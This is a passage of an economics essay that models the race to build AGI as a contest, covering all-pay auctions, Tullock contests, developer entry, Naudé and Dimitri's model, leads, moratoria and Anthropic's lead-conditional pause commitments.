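Contestants spend 100 percent of the prize on average, but they can spend much more in a particular contest. If two equal contestants are each equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 100 percent of the prize, their bids add up to more than the prize exactly half the time, and in those cases the total averages 133 percent. Baye and colleagues (1999) show that the chance of overspending falls only slightly, to 44 percent, as the number of contestants grows without limit.

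Economists call this overdissipation, a term with two meanings. Expected overdissipation means that total bids exceed the prize on average, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Realised overdissipation means that total bids exceed the prize in a particular contest. This is common when the contestants are evenly matched but rare when they are not. In the 100/60 example, total bids exceed 100 only about 3 percent of the time.

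If developers turn out to have spent more on the race than winning it was worth, that alone won't show that any of them blundered. Each may have made a sensible bet, even though some lost. But if developers could see beforehand that their combined plans would cost more than the prize on average, at least one of them would do better to quit. Continuing to spend that much makes sense only if developers have wrong beliefs or want something besides the prize. For example, two equal developers who both think a prize worth 100 is worth 200 will spend a combined 200 on average.

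### Is this what is happening in AI?

AI investment is now so large that the all-pay auction looks like a natural explanation for it. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they indicated in January.

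The size of the spending is not evidence for the model, because the model gives total spending as a share of V, nobody knows V, and one can always choose a value that fits. If all of the roughly $730 billion were effort in a one-year race between equals, the implied prize would be $730 billion. If the race lasted five years at that rate, the prize would be $3.65 trillion. If only a fifth of the money went into a one-year race, it would be $146 billion.

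The all-pay auction model poorly predicts how spending varies between firms. Fitzgerald gives planned spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The biggest spender plans to spend about 1.6 times as much as the smallest. In the symmetric all-pay equilibrium, the bids of four equal contestants would be that close together only about 3 times in 1,000. Usually one or two would spend a great deal and the others hardly anything. One would expect similar budgets in a Tullock contest where luck plays a large part, because equal contestants then spend equal amounts.

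Capital budgets are a poor measure of effort, though, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

### What the capital budgets pay for

Data centres serve customers as well as research, so a firm with a large cloud business would build them even if nobody were racing to AGI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103 percent in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's cloud business grew 39 percent, to $46 billion.

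Chips that earn cloud revenue can still be part of the race, because some cloud customers are AI developers who rent them to train their own models. A data centre can therefore be an ordinary business for its owner even when its tenant is using it to compete. Working out how much of the $730 billion counts as contest effort would require knowing how much computing goes to research aimed at winning, regardless of who owns the data centres.

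### Whether the losers' research is wasted

In a contest for import licences, full dissipation means that society loses resources worth as much as the prize. In research, the winner's spending produces the technology, so duplication is at most what the losers spend. In an all-pay auction between equals, the losers' total spending averages a third of the prize with two contestants and 47 percent with ten.

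Even the losers' spending may do some good, because other labs can learn from their methods and a losing model may still be a useful product that keeps the winner's prices down. But V measures only what winning is worth to the developer. If much of that value comes from taking business or power away from others, society gains less from a win than the winner does. Rent dissipation therefore shows how much of their own gain the developers compete away, but not whether the world is investing too much in AI.

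### When money runs out

The simple all-pay auction assumes that contestants can pay for any bid worth making. Paying was getting harder in the third quarter of 2026. Finance.ua reports that the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which is the money left after paying for operations and investments, fell from $36.4 billion a year earlier to negative $45.2 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares in the quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $218 billion in nine months, and cites a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

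Budget limits make spending a poorer guide to the prize's value. Suppose two equal developers can each raise no more than 30, and both know it. For a prize of 100, both will spend 30, since an even chance of winning is worth 50. They will do the same for a prize of 1,000 or 100,000. When developers spend up to their limits, an observer can infer how much investors will lend, but not how much more than 60 the prize is worth. Such limits would also make similar firms spend similar amounts, which is another possible reason for the even budgets above.

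But the budgets have not obviously run out. The bond sales show that lenders were still willing to lend. Microsoft had free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the quarter, and Fitzgerald attributes the $5 billion cut in its planned spending to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, which suggests that at least some of the limit on spending was physical.

Some people think AGI would be worth so much that the prize has no practical limit. The model is then uninformative, because any increase in the chance of winning would justify any cost, and every developer should spend all the money it can raise, including by selling whatever it can spare. Microsoft's unspent cash is evidence against this prediction, unless Microsoft doubts that more money would improve its chances or that the prize is worth so much. A usable prediction from an all-pay auction requires a finite estimate of the prize's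 value, justified by something other than how much developers are spending.

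## How many developers enter and how their number changes spending

The calculations so far use a fixed number of developers. In practice, a valuable prize attracts new developers, and their entry changes how much the others spend.

### Why each spends less while the total grows

In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100, two developers spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while five spend 16 each, or 80 in total. Spending works like buying lottery tickets. An extra ticket raises the buyer's chance of winning but makes every existing ticket less likely to win, including the buyer's own. When two developers hold 25 tickets each, half of that loss falls on the buyer. If five developers held the same 50 tickets in equal shares, only a fifth would, so each would have more reason to buy another.

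When r is 1, multiplying the earlier formula for each developer's effort by the number of developers, n, gives

total spending = V(1 − 1/n)

Total spending rises with n but never reaches V, so each developer must spend less as more enter. A third developer spends 22.2, but the first two each cut their spending by 2.8, so the total rises by only 16.7. A sixth developer would add just 3.3 to the total.

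More spending can also shorten the race. If each developer's rate of discovery is proportional to its spending, as in Loury's patent race, a race between five developers who spend 80 in total will take, on average, five-eighths as long as one between two developers who spend 50 in total.

### How many will pay to enter

Before a developer can compete, it has to hire a team and secure a large amount of computing power. Suppose this costs 4, in addition to what it then spends on winning. With n developers in the race, each expects V/n² before paying the entry cost. If V is 100, that is 6.25 with four developers, 4 with five and 2.8 with six. If developers decide one after another and can see who is already in, the fifth just breaks even and the sixth stays out, because it would lose 1.2.

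The five developers spend 80 on research and 20 on entry, which together equal the value of the prize. Developers keep entering as long as they can expect a profit, and once no profit is left, their total spending must equal their total expected winnings. The two are exactly equal only when the last developer to enter expects to break even. With an entry cost of 5, four developers would enter, spend 95 in total and each keep an expected profit of 1.25.

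The number of entrants is roughly the square root of the ratio of the prize to the entry cost. If entry costs 4, a prize of 100 attracts five developers, and a prize of 400 is needed to attract ten. If the prize and the entry cost both grew tenfold, the number of developers would stay the same. The rising cost of building a frontier model therefore doesn't imply fewer developers, unless the prize they expect is growing more slowly.

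Decisiveness matters at least as much. The table keeps the prize at 100 and the entry cost at 4.

| Decisiveness | Developers who enter | Spent on research | Spent on entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 52 | 98 |
| r = 1 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| r = 1.5 | 2 | 75 | 8 | 83 |
| r = 2 | 1 | almost 0 | 4 | about 4 |

When r is 2, two equal developers would together spend as much as the prize is worth, so the second could not recover its entry cost. The first is then the only entrant and hardly needs to spend anything. The all-pay auction gives the same result, since Siegel showed that at most one contestant can expect to gain from a contest with one prize.

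The last row depends heavily on developers entering in turn. If two enter at the same time, each unaware of the other, they cannot recover their entry costs, and neither has a reason to leave. They will then spend an average of 100 on research as well as the 8 they spent on entry. The presence of several AGI developers is therefore not good evidence that r is low.

### Removing the strongest contestant

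Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, showed that total effort in an all-pay auction can rise when the strongest contestant leaves. In their example, a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude those who value the favour most. Economists call this the exclusion principle.

Suppose A values the prize at 100, while B and C each value it at 50. If C stays out, A bids 25 on average. B bids nothing half the time and averages 12.5 overall, so the expected total is 37.5. No other equilibrium among the three gives a higher total. Without A, B and C are evenly matched, so neither is discouraged from bidding, and they spend a combined average of 50.

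The same calculation applies if all three value the prize at 100 but B and C pay twice as much as A for each unit of research. Removing A then raises expected research from 37.5 units to 50, and expected spending from 50 to 100.

Excluding a contestant raises total spending only if the remaining contestants value the prize similarly. If B's value is still 50, C's would have to be above about 41. If C's value were 30, B and C would together spend only 24 without A.

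Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, objected that a politician who can choose who competes can probably also choose the rule for winning. The politician could then do better with a handicap under which A wins only if it outbids everyone else by a set margin. A responds by adding the margin to every bid, and B bids as before. With a margin just below 50, the expected total approaches 87.5, and A keeps almost none of its profit. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2012), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests*, studied a handicap that multiplies each contestant's effort by a weight. The best weights put the two strongest contestants on equal terms and bring in 75. Either handicap raises more than the 50 the politician could get by excluding A.

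The principle also fails when luck plays a large enough part. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) showed that it doesn't apply to a lottery contest, which is a Tullock contest with r = 1. With the same three values, A spends 24 and the others spend 8 each, for a total of 40. Without A, B and C raise their spending to 12.5 each, but the total falls to 25. A's presence hadn't discouraged them much, because even a small effort gave them a reasonable chance of winning. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2023) found that the principle can even be reversed when contestants are unequal and their performance is partly random.

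A government could remove the leader from the AGI race, for instance by blocking its training runs. If the race is close to an all-pay auction and the next two developers are well matched, total spending by the remaining developers may rise. If the race is closer to a lottery, their total spending should fall. Nobody has measured r, which describes how strongly relative spending determines the winner, for AI, so a government that wants to slow the race can't assume that removing the leader would work.

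### The case for two research teams

A sponsor who offers a prize for an invention may want to limit the number of entrants. In their 1999 work on research tournaments, Fullerton and McAfee argued that the best number is two for a large class of contests.

Suppose a sponsor wants 50 units of research, r is 1 and each team has a fixed cost of 4. With two teams, the prize has to be 100. Each team spends 25 on research and expects a profit of 21 after its fixed cost, so the sponsor can charge each team 21 to enter, which reduces its net cost to 58. With five teams, a prize of 62.5 produces the same research, but each team would lose 1.5 on average. The sponsor would have to cover those losses, which raises its cost to 70. In both cases the sponsor pays for the research plus every team's fixed cost, so each additional team adds 4 to the sponsor's cost without increasing the research. A single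 team would cost even less, but it would have no reason to do the research without a rival.

When teams differ in ability, the sponsor wants the two best. Fullerton and McAfee found that an ordinary auction of places in the contest may fail to select them, so they proposed a different auction. Franke and colleagues note that many contests with a large number of possible entrants end up with only two active ones.

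The argument assumes that a unit of research is equally useful whichever lab does it. That is doubtful if each lab tends to pursue its own approach, because a third lab may then try something the other two would not. The argument also depends on a sponsor who sets the prize and controls entry, and the AGI race has none. A government that decided to buy AGI could become that sponsor, which is close to what the first economists to model the race proposed.

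### Naudé and Dimitri's model

*The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) examines how a government could influence the number of teams in the race. It builds on work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that extra teams can make a race more dangerous but did not explain what determines the number of teams.

They call their model an all-pay contest because losers pay too. Luck still matters, though, and the biggest investor isn't sure to win. If team 1 invests x₁ and team 2 invests x₂, team 1's chance of building AGI first is

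a × x₁ / (b + x₁ + x₂)

Here a is the highest chance of success that a team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is for that team. If b were 0 and a were 1 for both teams, this would be Tullock's formula with r = 1. Otherwise there is some chance that nobody succeeds. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c.

The unusual part is what the teams want. Each maximises its chance of winning, provided that it doesn't expect to lose money. More investment always raises the chance of winning, so a team keeps investing until its expected profit is zero. That happens when total investment, its own plus its rival's, reaches

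a/c − b

which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient.

A team with a = 0.4, c = 0.05 and b = 2 has a coefficient of 0.4/0.05 − 2 = 6. If it is alone, it invests 6, which costs 0.3 and gives it a 30 percent chance of a prize worth 1, so it breaks even on average.

If a rival with a coefficient of 3 enters and invests 1, the first team invests 5 to bring the total to 6. But the rival loses money whenever the total is above 3, so it withdraws and the first team goes back to investing 6. The only equilibrium is for the first team to invest 6 and the rival nothing. With any number of teams, only those with the highest coefficient take part, and if several are tied, they can divide the investment between them in any way. If no team has a coefficient above zero, nobody enters.

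Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of teams competing for AGI will probably never be very large, and that AGI may therefore be easier to control than people had feared. They cited the dominance of Amazon, IBM and Google in American patent applications for machine learning, and guessed that about half a dozen teams were serious contenders.

However, the model predicts one entrant, not half a dozen, unless several teams have exactly the same coefficient. A rival with a coefficient of 5.99 would stay out, just as one with a coefficient of 3 would. The patents were not a good guide either, because the three firms did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which have both since led Epoch AI's capabilities index.

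### When the leading team wants a profit

The result depends on the teams' goal. If the leading team instead maximised its expected profit and faced no rivals, it would invest only 2, for a 20 percent chance of winning at a cost of 0.1. At that level of investment, any rival with a coefficient above 2 would also enter.

If the rival has a coefficient of 3 and still maximises its chance of winning, it invests until the total reaches 3. In equilibrium the leading team invests 1.875 and the rival 1.125. Together they invest half as much as one team did alone. If the rival's b and c are the same as the leader's, the chance that somebody builds AGI falls from 30 percent to about 21 percent.

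Naudé and Dimitri prove that fewer teams compete when the leading team maximises its chance of success rather than its profit, because a leader determined to win invests so much that no other team can afford to follow. A leader that maximises profit invests less, which lets others enter. The paper's literature review ends by stating this result backwards.

They changed only the leading team's goal. If both teams in the example maximise profit, both still enter, investing about 1.97 and 0.48. So the conclusion that only one team will enter holds only if the strongest team is willing to give up all its expected profit for a better chance of winning. That might describe a state project, or a lab that believes the world depends on its being first and can find backers who will accept breaking even, but it doesn't fit a company whose shareholders expect a return well.

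### A second prize and a tax

Naudé and Dimitri thought banning work towards AGI was infeasible, so they looked for ways to steer the race. One is to reward advanced AI that falls short of AGI. Suppose such a system is worth 0.2 to the team, and the team's chance of ending up with it follows the same formula as before, with 0.5 in place of a. The team then invests as if a had risen from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The coefficient rises from 6 to 8, and the team invests 8.

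That extra investment also raises the chance of AGI from 30 to 32 percent. (The paper's formula gives 40 percent, but it counts the value of the second prize as if it were an extra chance of AGI.) Naudé and Dimitri accept that a second prize makes AGI more likely and say that this makes public control more urgent. They still recommend a second prize because, they argue, it would encourage teams to invest in a friendly AGI, meaning one that serves human welfare, and would make competing too expensive for some teams.

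They also recommend taxing whoever builds AGI, at a rate that depends on how friendly the AGI is and might reach 100 percent for the least friendly. A 25 percent tax reduces the prize from 1 to 0.75, so the coefficient becomes 0.75 × 0.4/0.05 − 2 = 4. Investment falls by a third, but the chance of AGI falls only from 30 to about 27 percent. At a tax of 75 percent or more, this team would invest nothing.

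These two policies have opposite effects on investment. Naudé and Dimitri observe that a tax works in the model like a negative second prize. In the example the two cancel out exactly, so a team that faces the 25 percent tax and can also win the second prize invests 6, the same as with neither.

Teams in this model choose only how much to invest, not how safe to be. Neither a tax that depends on friendliness nor a prize for a friendlier AGI can therefore lead teams to build a friendlier one. The tax reduces danger only by making AGI less likely, and the second prize makes AGI more likely.

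### Procurement and patents

Naudé and Dimitri wanted governments to offer the second prize through public procurement, by paying for AI that meets certain conditions. Some conditions could restrict the AI itself, such as limits on its autonomy or a ban on having its own goals. Others could govern its relations with people. A government might favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, or require developers to test a system in a virtual world first. They took these ideas from the philosopher David Chalmers, who doubted that a virtual world would securely contain an AGI. Public money could also fund research into improving human intelligence, including brain implants and genetic engineering, so that people could keep up with AI or merge with it.

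Naudé and Dimitri's main argument for procurement is that it would let a government coordinate the search. The European Union already has a procedure, the innovation partnership, in which public authorities and selected firms agree to develop something together. AGI would also be an unusual public good, because a single successful effort could benefit every country. They therefore thought a coalition of governments such as the EU should lead the work, rather than private firms. They acknowledged that this would amount to nationalising AGI, which they thought might also prevent misuse and keep private monopolies from taking all the gains.

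Little of this comes from the model, which doesn't include a government, cooperation between teams or public benefit. It supports the proposal only by showing that a second prize would attract investment.

Their last proposal is to change patent law. An AGI might invent things, and if its owner could patent them all, the prize for being first would be much larger. They say this would draw more teams into the race. In their model, it would make the existing team invest more. Doubling the prize would raise the coefficient in the example from 6 to 14, but the race would still have only one team. They leave the question to later research.

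### Making the proposals work together

The second prize and the tax make more sense together if teams can choose to be safe at some cost. Suppose the government's conditions raise a team's cost per unit of investment from 0.05 to 0.0625. The team's coefficient falls to 4.4, and an otherwise identical rival that ignores the conditions, with a coefficient of 6, will drive it out. If the government taxes only the rival at 25 percent, the rival's coefficient falls to 4 and only the team that meets the conditions stays in the race.

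Here the tax is enough without the second prize. Also giving the careful team the prize would only raise its investment from 4.4 to 6. But if the conditions raised the unit cost to 0.08, the careful team's coefficient would be 3 with the tax alone, which is too low, and 4.25 with both policies. So there is a case for using both when safety is expensive, provided that only teams that meet the conditions can win the prize.

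This requires the government to judge how safe an AGI is, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The government also has to be able to collect the tax. A developer whose AGI has caused a catastrophe may have nothing left to tax, and one whose AGI gives it power over governments may refuse to pay.

The tax has to reach every serious contender too. Naudé and Dimitri agreed that countries would eventually need to coordinate, but thought the need was perhaps not pressing because only a handful of countries did advanced AI research. In their model, two countries are enough to cause a problem. Suppose one country imposes the 25 percent tax on a team with a coefficient of 6, while another leaves a team with a coefficient of 5 untaxed. The first team's coefficient falls to 4, so it quits and the foreign team enters. Total investment falls only from 6 to 5, and the country that imposed the tax no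 longer has authority over the developer.

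## Unequal contestants and what a large lead allows

When one contestant is clearly stronger or further ahead, the weaker one often gives up or tries less hard, and the stronger one can then relax. Economists call this the discouragement effect. This is a reason for some hope about AI safety, since a developer with a large lead might have room to be cautious.

### A favourite and an underdog

Suppose developer A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 60, in a Tullock contest with r = 1. If A spends x and B spends y, one more unit of spending raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². A therefore stops where 100y/(x + y)² = 1, and B stops where 60x/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if 100y = 60x, which means that each developer spends the same fraction of what the prize is worth to it. Solving for the two efforts gives

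x = 100² × 60 / 160² = 23.4

y = 100 × 60² / 160² = 14.1

A wins 62.5 percent of the time. Total spending is 37.5, only 6 percent less than the 40 that two developers would spend, at 20 each, if both valued the prize at 80. In an all-pay auction, the same change in values reduces average total spending from 80 to 48, because B cannot win by luck if it spends less than A. When luck matters, the gap in values must be much larger to discourage spending as much. With values of 150 and 10, the total falls to 9.4.

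### Committing first

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, asked what happens if one contestant can commit to its effort before the other chooses. He found that the favourite commits to more than it would otherwise spend and the underdog commits to less. In the example, the results are:

| | A spends | B spends | Total | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
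| Both choose at once | 23.4 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 8.4 |
| A commits first | 41.7 | 8.3 | 50 | 41.7 | 1.7 |
| B commits first | 21 | 9 | 30 | 49 | 9 |

An extra unit of effort matters most when the contest is close. If A commits to a large effort, the contest becomes more lopsided, so B cuts back. B can't deter A this way, because extra effort from B would make the contest closer and A would respond by increasing its own. B does better to commit first to a small effort, which leads A to reduce its effort too. Both are then better off than if they had chosen simultaneously. Two equal contestants gain nothing from going first in this game.

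A developer could commit by signing a large contract for computing power, but only if rivals can see the contract and the developer can't easily get out of it. Buying chips that it could resell or use to serve customers is a weaker commitment. The example implies that announcements of huge budgets are more worrying from the favourite, because they raise total spending, whereas an early announcement by the underdog would lower it.

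### A head start

A developer can also be stronger because it has already done some of the work. Suppose A and B both value the prize at 100 in an all-pay auction, but A has a head start worth 40 units of research. B must spend more than 40 to have any chance of winning.

In equilibrium, A spends nothing 40 percent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to spend anything up to 60. B also spends nothing 40 percent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to spend anything from 40 to 100. If A spends x, it wins with probability (40 + x)/100, so its expected payoff is always 40. If B spends y, it wins with probability y/100, so its expected payoff is always zero. Expected effort is 0.6 × 30 = 18 for A and 0.6 × 70 = 42 for B. The total is 60, compared with 100 without the head start.

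The effect is different when luck helps decide the winner. The table adds a Tullock contest with r = 1 in which A's head start counts as effort it has already made.

| Head start | All-pay auction: leader, laggard | Total | Tullock contest: leader, laggard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50 | 100 | 25, 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 40.5, 49.5 | 90 | 15, 25 | 40 |
| 40 | 18, 42 | 60 | 0, 23.2 | 23.2 |
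| 100 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Most of the reduction in effort comes from the leader, which relies on its earlier work. The laggard in the Tullock contest hardly reduces its effort even when it starts 40 behind. A head start of 100 ends the race under either rule. To win the auction, the laggard would have to spend more than the prize is worth. In the Tullock contest, its first unit of effort would add no more than one unit to its expected winnings.

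### Races over time

These contestants choose their effort once, but real developers can watch each other and quit along the way. A tiny lead can then end the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of making a discovery rises with experience. The research is profitable for one firm but not for two, and neither firm can speed up. If one starts even a day earlier, the other drops out at once.

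The follower quits even though it might have won by luck. If both firms continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from then on, whatever its rival did. The leader would then certainly stay in, so the follower would have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it quits early to avoid the losses in between. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that in a race to a finishing line, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

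The race becomes competitive again if the follower can leapfrog the leader, that is, become the favourite and not merely win by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen. Research may come in stages, so a follower that makes an early breakthrough can start the next stage while the former leader is still in the previous one. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader can react.

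To illustrate the delay, suppose the prize is worth 100. In each period, a firm can advance one step at a cost of 5 or sprint two steps at a cost of 12, without seeing what its rival is doing. If the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away, the follower gives up 86 percent of the time and otherwise sprints. The leader sprints 76 percent of the time, in case the follower does. If the follower is three steps away, it always gives up, so a leader with this two-step lead can take the cheaper single step.

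In other models, the follower keeps competing but puts in less effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race.

In a simple example, two equal developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs. Each breakthrough is a separate Tullock contest with r = 1. If both have made one, each spends 25 on the last round and expects a payoff of 25. If only one developer has made a breakthrough, it gets 100 if it wins the next round and expects 25 if it loses, so winning is worth 75 more to it than losing. Its rival gains only 25 from winning, because that would just draw it level. The leader spends 14.1 in that round, the laggard spends 4.7, and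 the leader wins the prize 87.5 percent of the time.

Whether the leader or the laggard tries harder depends on what the lead does. A head start replaces effort, so the leader spends less than the laggard, but in a race with stages, being ahead makes the next stage worth more to the leader, so it spends more. Actual AI leads probably have both effects. The evidence from people is also mixed. In a laboratory test of the model from *Racing with uncertainty* (1987), leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

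### Spending a lead on caution

A developer six months ahead could, in principle, spend five of those months on safety and still finish first, but this would use up most of a lead that is valuable to it.

In the all-pay example, the leader's expected payoff equals its head start. If it gives up 10 units of a 40-unit lead to make its system safer, its expected payoff falls from 40 to 30, and total spending on the race rises from 60 to 70 because the laggard has a better chance. A leader can give up part of its lead without lowering its expected payoff only if the lead is larger than the 100 needed to end the race. A developer with a head start of 120, for example, could give up 20. With a lead of 100 or less, a leader will be cautious only if it cares enough about the disaster it might cause.

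### When a leader would accept a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that concern to a contest between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. The goal is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state either races or pauses to maximise safety. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

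A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and a larger σ makes the lead matter less. This is the difference form of the contest success function. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 if σ is 0.1.

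The frontrunner prefers to pause alongside a pausing laggard if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − P) − 1

and prefers to pause even while the laggard races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − P) − 1

The laggard's conditions are the same with P in place of 1 − P. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they require the following values of C:

| | Equal states (P = 50%) | Large lead (P = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
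| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | any |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.8 |

A large lead makes the frontrunner much more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If C is 5, two equal states could settle on either a mutual pause or a mutual race, depending on trust. With a large lead at the same C, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too, so a mutual pause no longer depends on trust.

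If C is 3, inequality makes the contest more dangerous. Equal states could still sustain a mutual pause, but a distant laggard would race against a pausing frontrunner, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. The frontrunner still does better to pause. The risk of catastrophe is then about 5 percent (15 percent of 33 percent), compared with 15 percent if both race and zero if both pause.

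A smaller winner's advantage or a larger σ lowers all these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, though, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures luck. Two equal states that doubt superintelligence is possible might behave quite differently from two that are sure one of them will build it.

The model's assumptions also favor pausing. A mutual moratorium still ends with one state safely building superintelligence, as if the pause were certain to solve the safety problem, so it is closer to careful development than to a ban. If some risk remained after the pause, the moratorium would be worth less to both states.

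Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning, since a government can found a safety institute and still race.

Companies may have even less reason to pause. A company can lose its own value, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so it may act as if C were close to zero. With the large lead in the table, a leading company would still pause if the laggard did, because it would lose the prize in a catastrophe. But with C that low, the laggard would race, so the leader would too.

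### Anthropic's lead condition

In February 2026, Anthropic made one of its commitments to pause conditional on being ahead. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic will instead delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

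If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic separately commits to match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, keeps both conditions. It defines "highly capable" roughly as able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or as plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress.

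Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that the company could always have revised the old commitments if others failed to adopt similar ones.

The two commitments fit the contest models fairly well. A developer with a large lead can pause with little risk of losing it, and one with careful rivals has less to fear from pausing. But the commitments are weakest when developers are nearly level and some are careless, which is when a commitment would be most useful. The policy also doesn't define a "significant" lead, so a company that wanted to keep going could sincerely persuade itself that its lead was small.

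The policy also allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, and in November 2026 it did. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

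Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or would prevent an expensive accident, though one movement in a share price is weak evidence for either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and replies that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't. He also points out that a company can influence its rivals' safety practices from second place.

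### How much time a lead buys

The median model to lead Epoch AI's capabilities index held first place for only about seven weeks. A six-week delay could therefore erase most of a developer's lead over its closest rival, although public rankings leave out whatever companies have built but not released.

A leader has more room when its followers are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks models whose parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was 6–7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

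The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's four-month average, the actual lag would be nearly eight months. The paper also notes that the gap could be overstated, because companies that host open models for others may run them badly and make them look worse than they are.

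A four-month lead doesn't necessarily allow a four-month pause. A follower may speed up when it sees a chance to take the lead, as the laggard does in the all-pay example. But a leader that stops releasing new models gives its followers less to copy, so pausing releases might use up less of a lead than pausing training for the same time.

Followers with no hope of winning can also be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's cyber index, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A leader can't prevent that kind of harm by being cautious once an open model has caught up, but it can help defenders prepare in the months before then.

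## Contests in which racing raises a risk borne by everyone

A careless developer that is behind in the race can endanger a careful leader, because a large enough disaster harms even the developers that tried to prevent it. A contest model can represent this by making each developer's payoff depend both on who wins and on whether any developer causes a catastrophe.

### What a shared catastrophe changes

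Let F be the probability of catastrophe and p a developer's chance of winning if there is none. Losing safely counts as 0 and a catastrophe as −1. A developer's expected payoff is then

(1 − F) × p × π − F

where π is the value of the prize divided by what the developer would lose in a catastrophe. A developer with π = 0.5 would gain half as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe.

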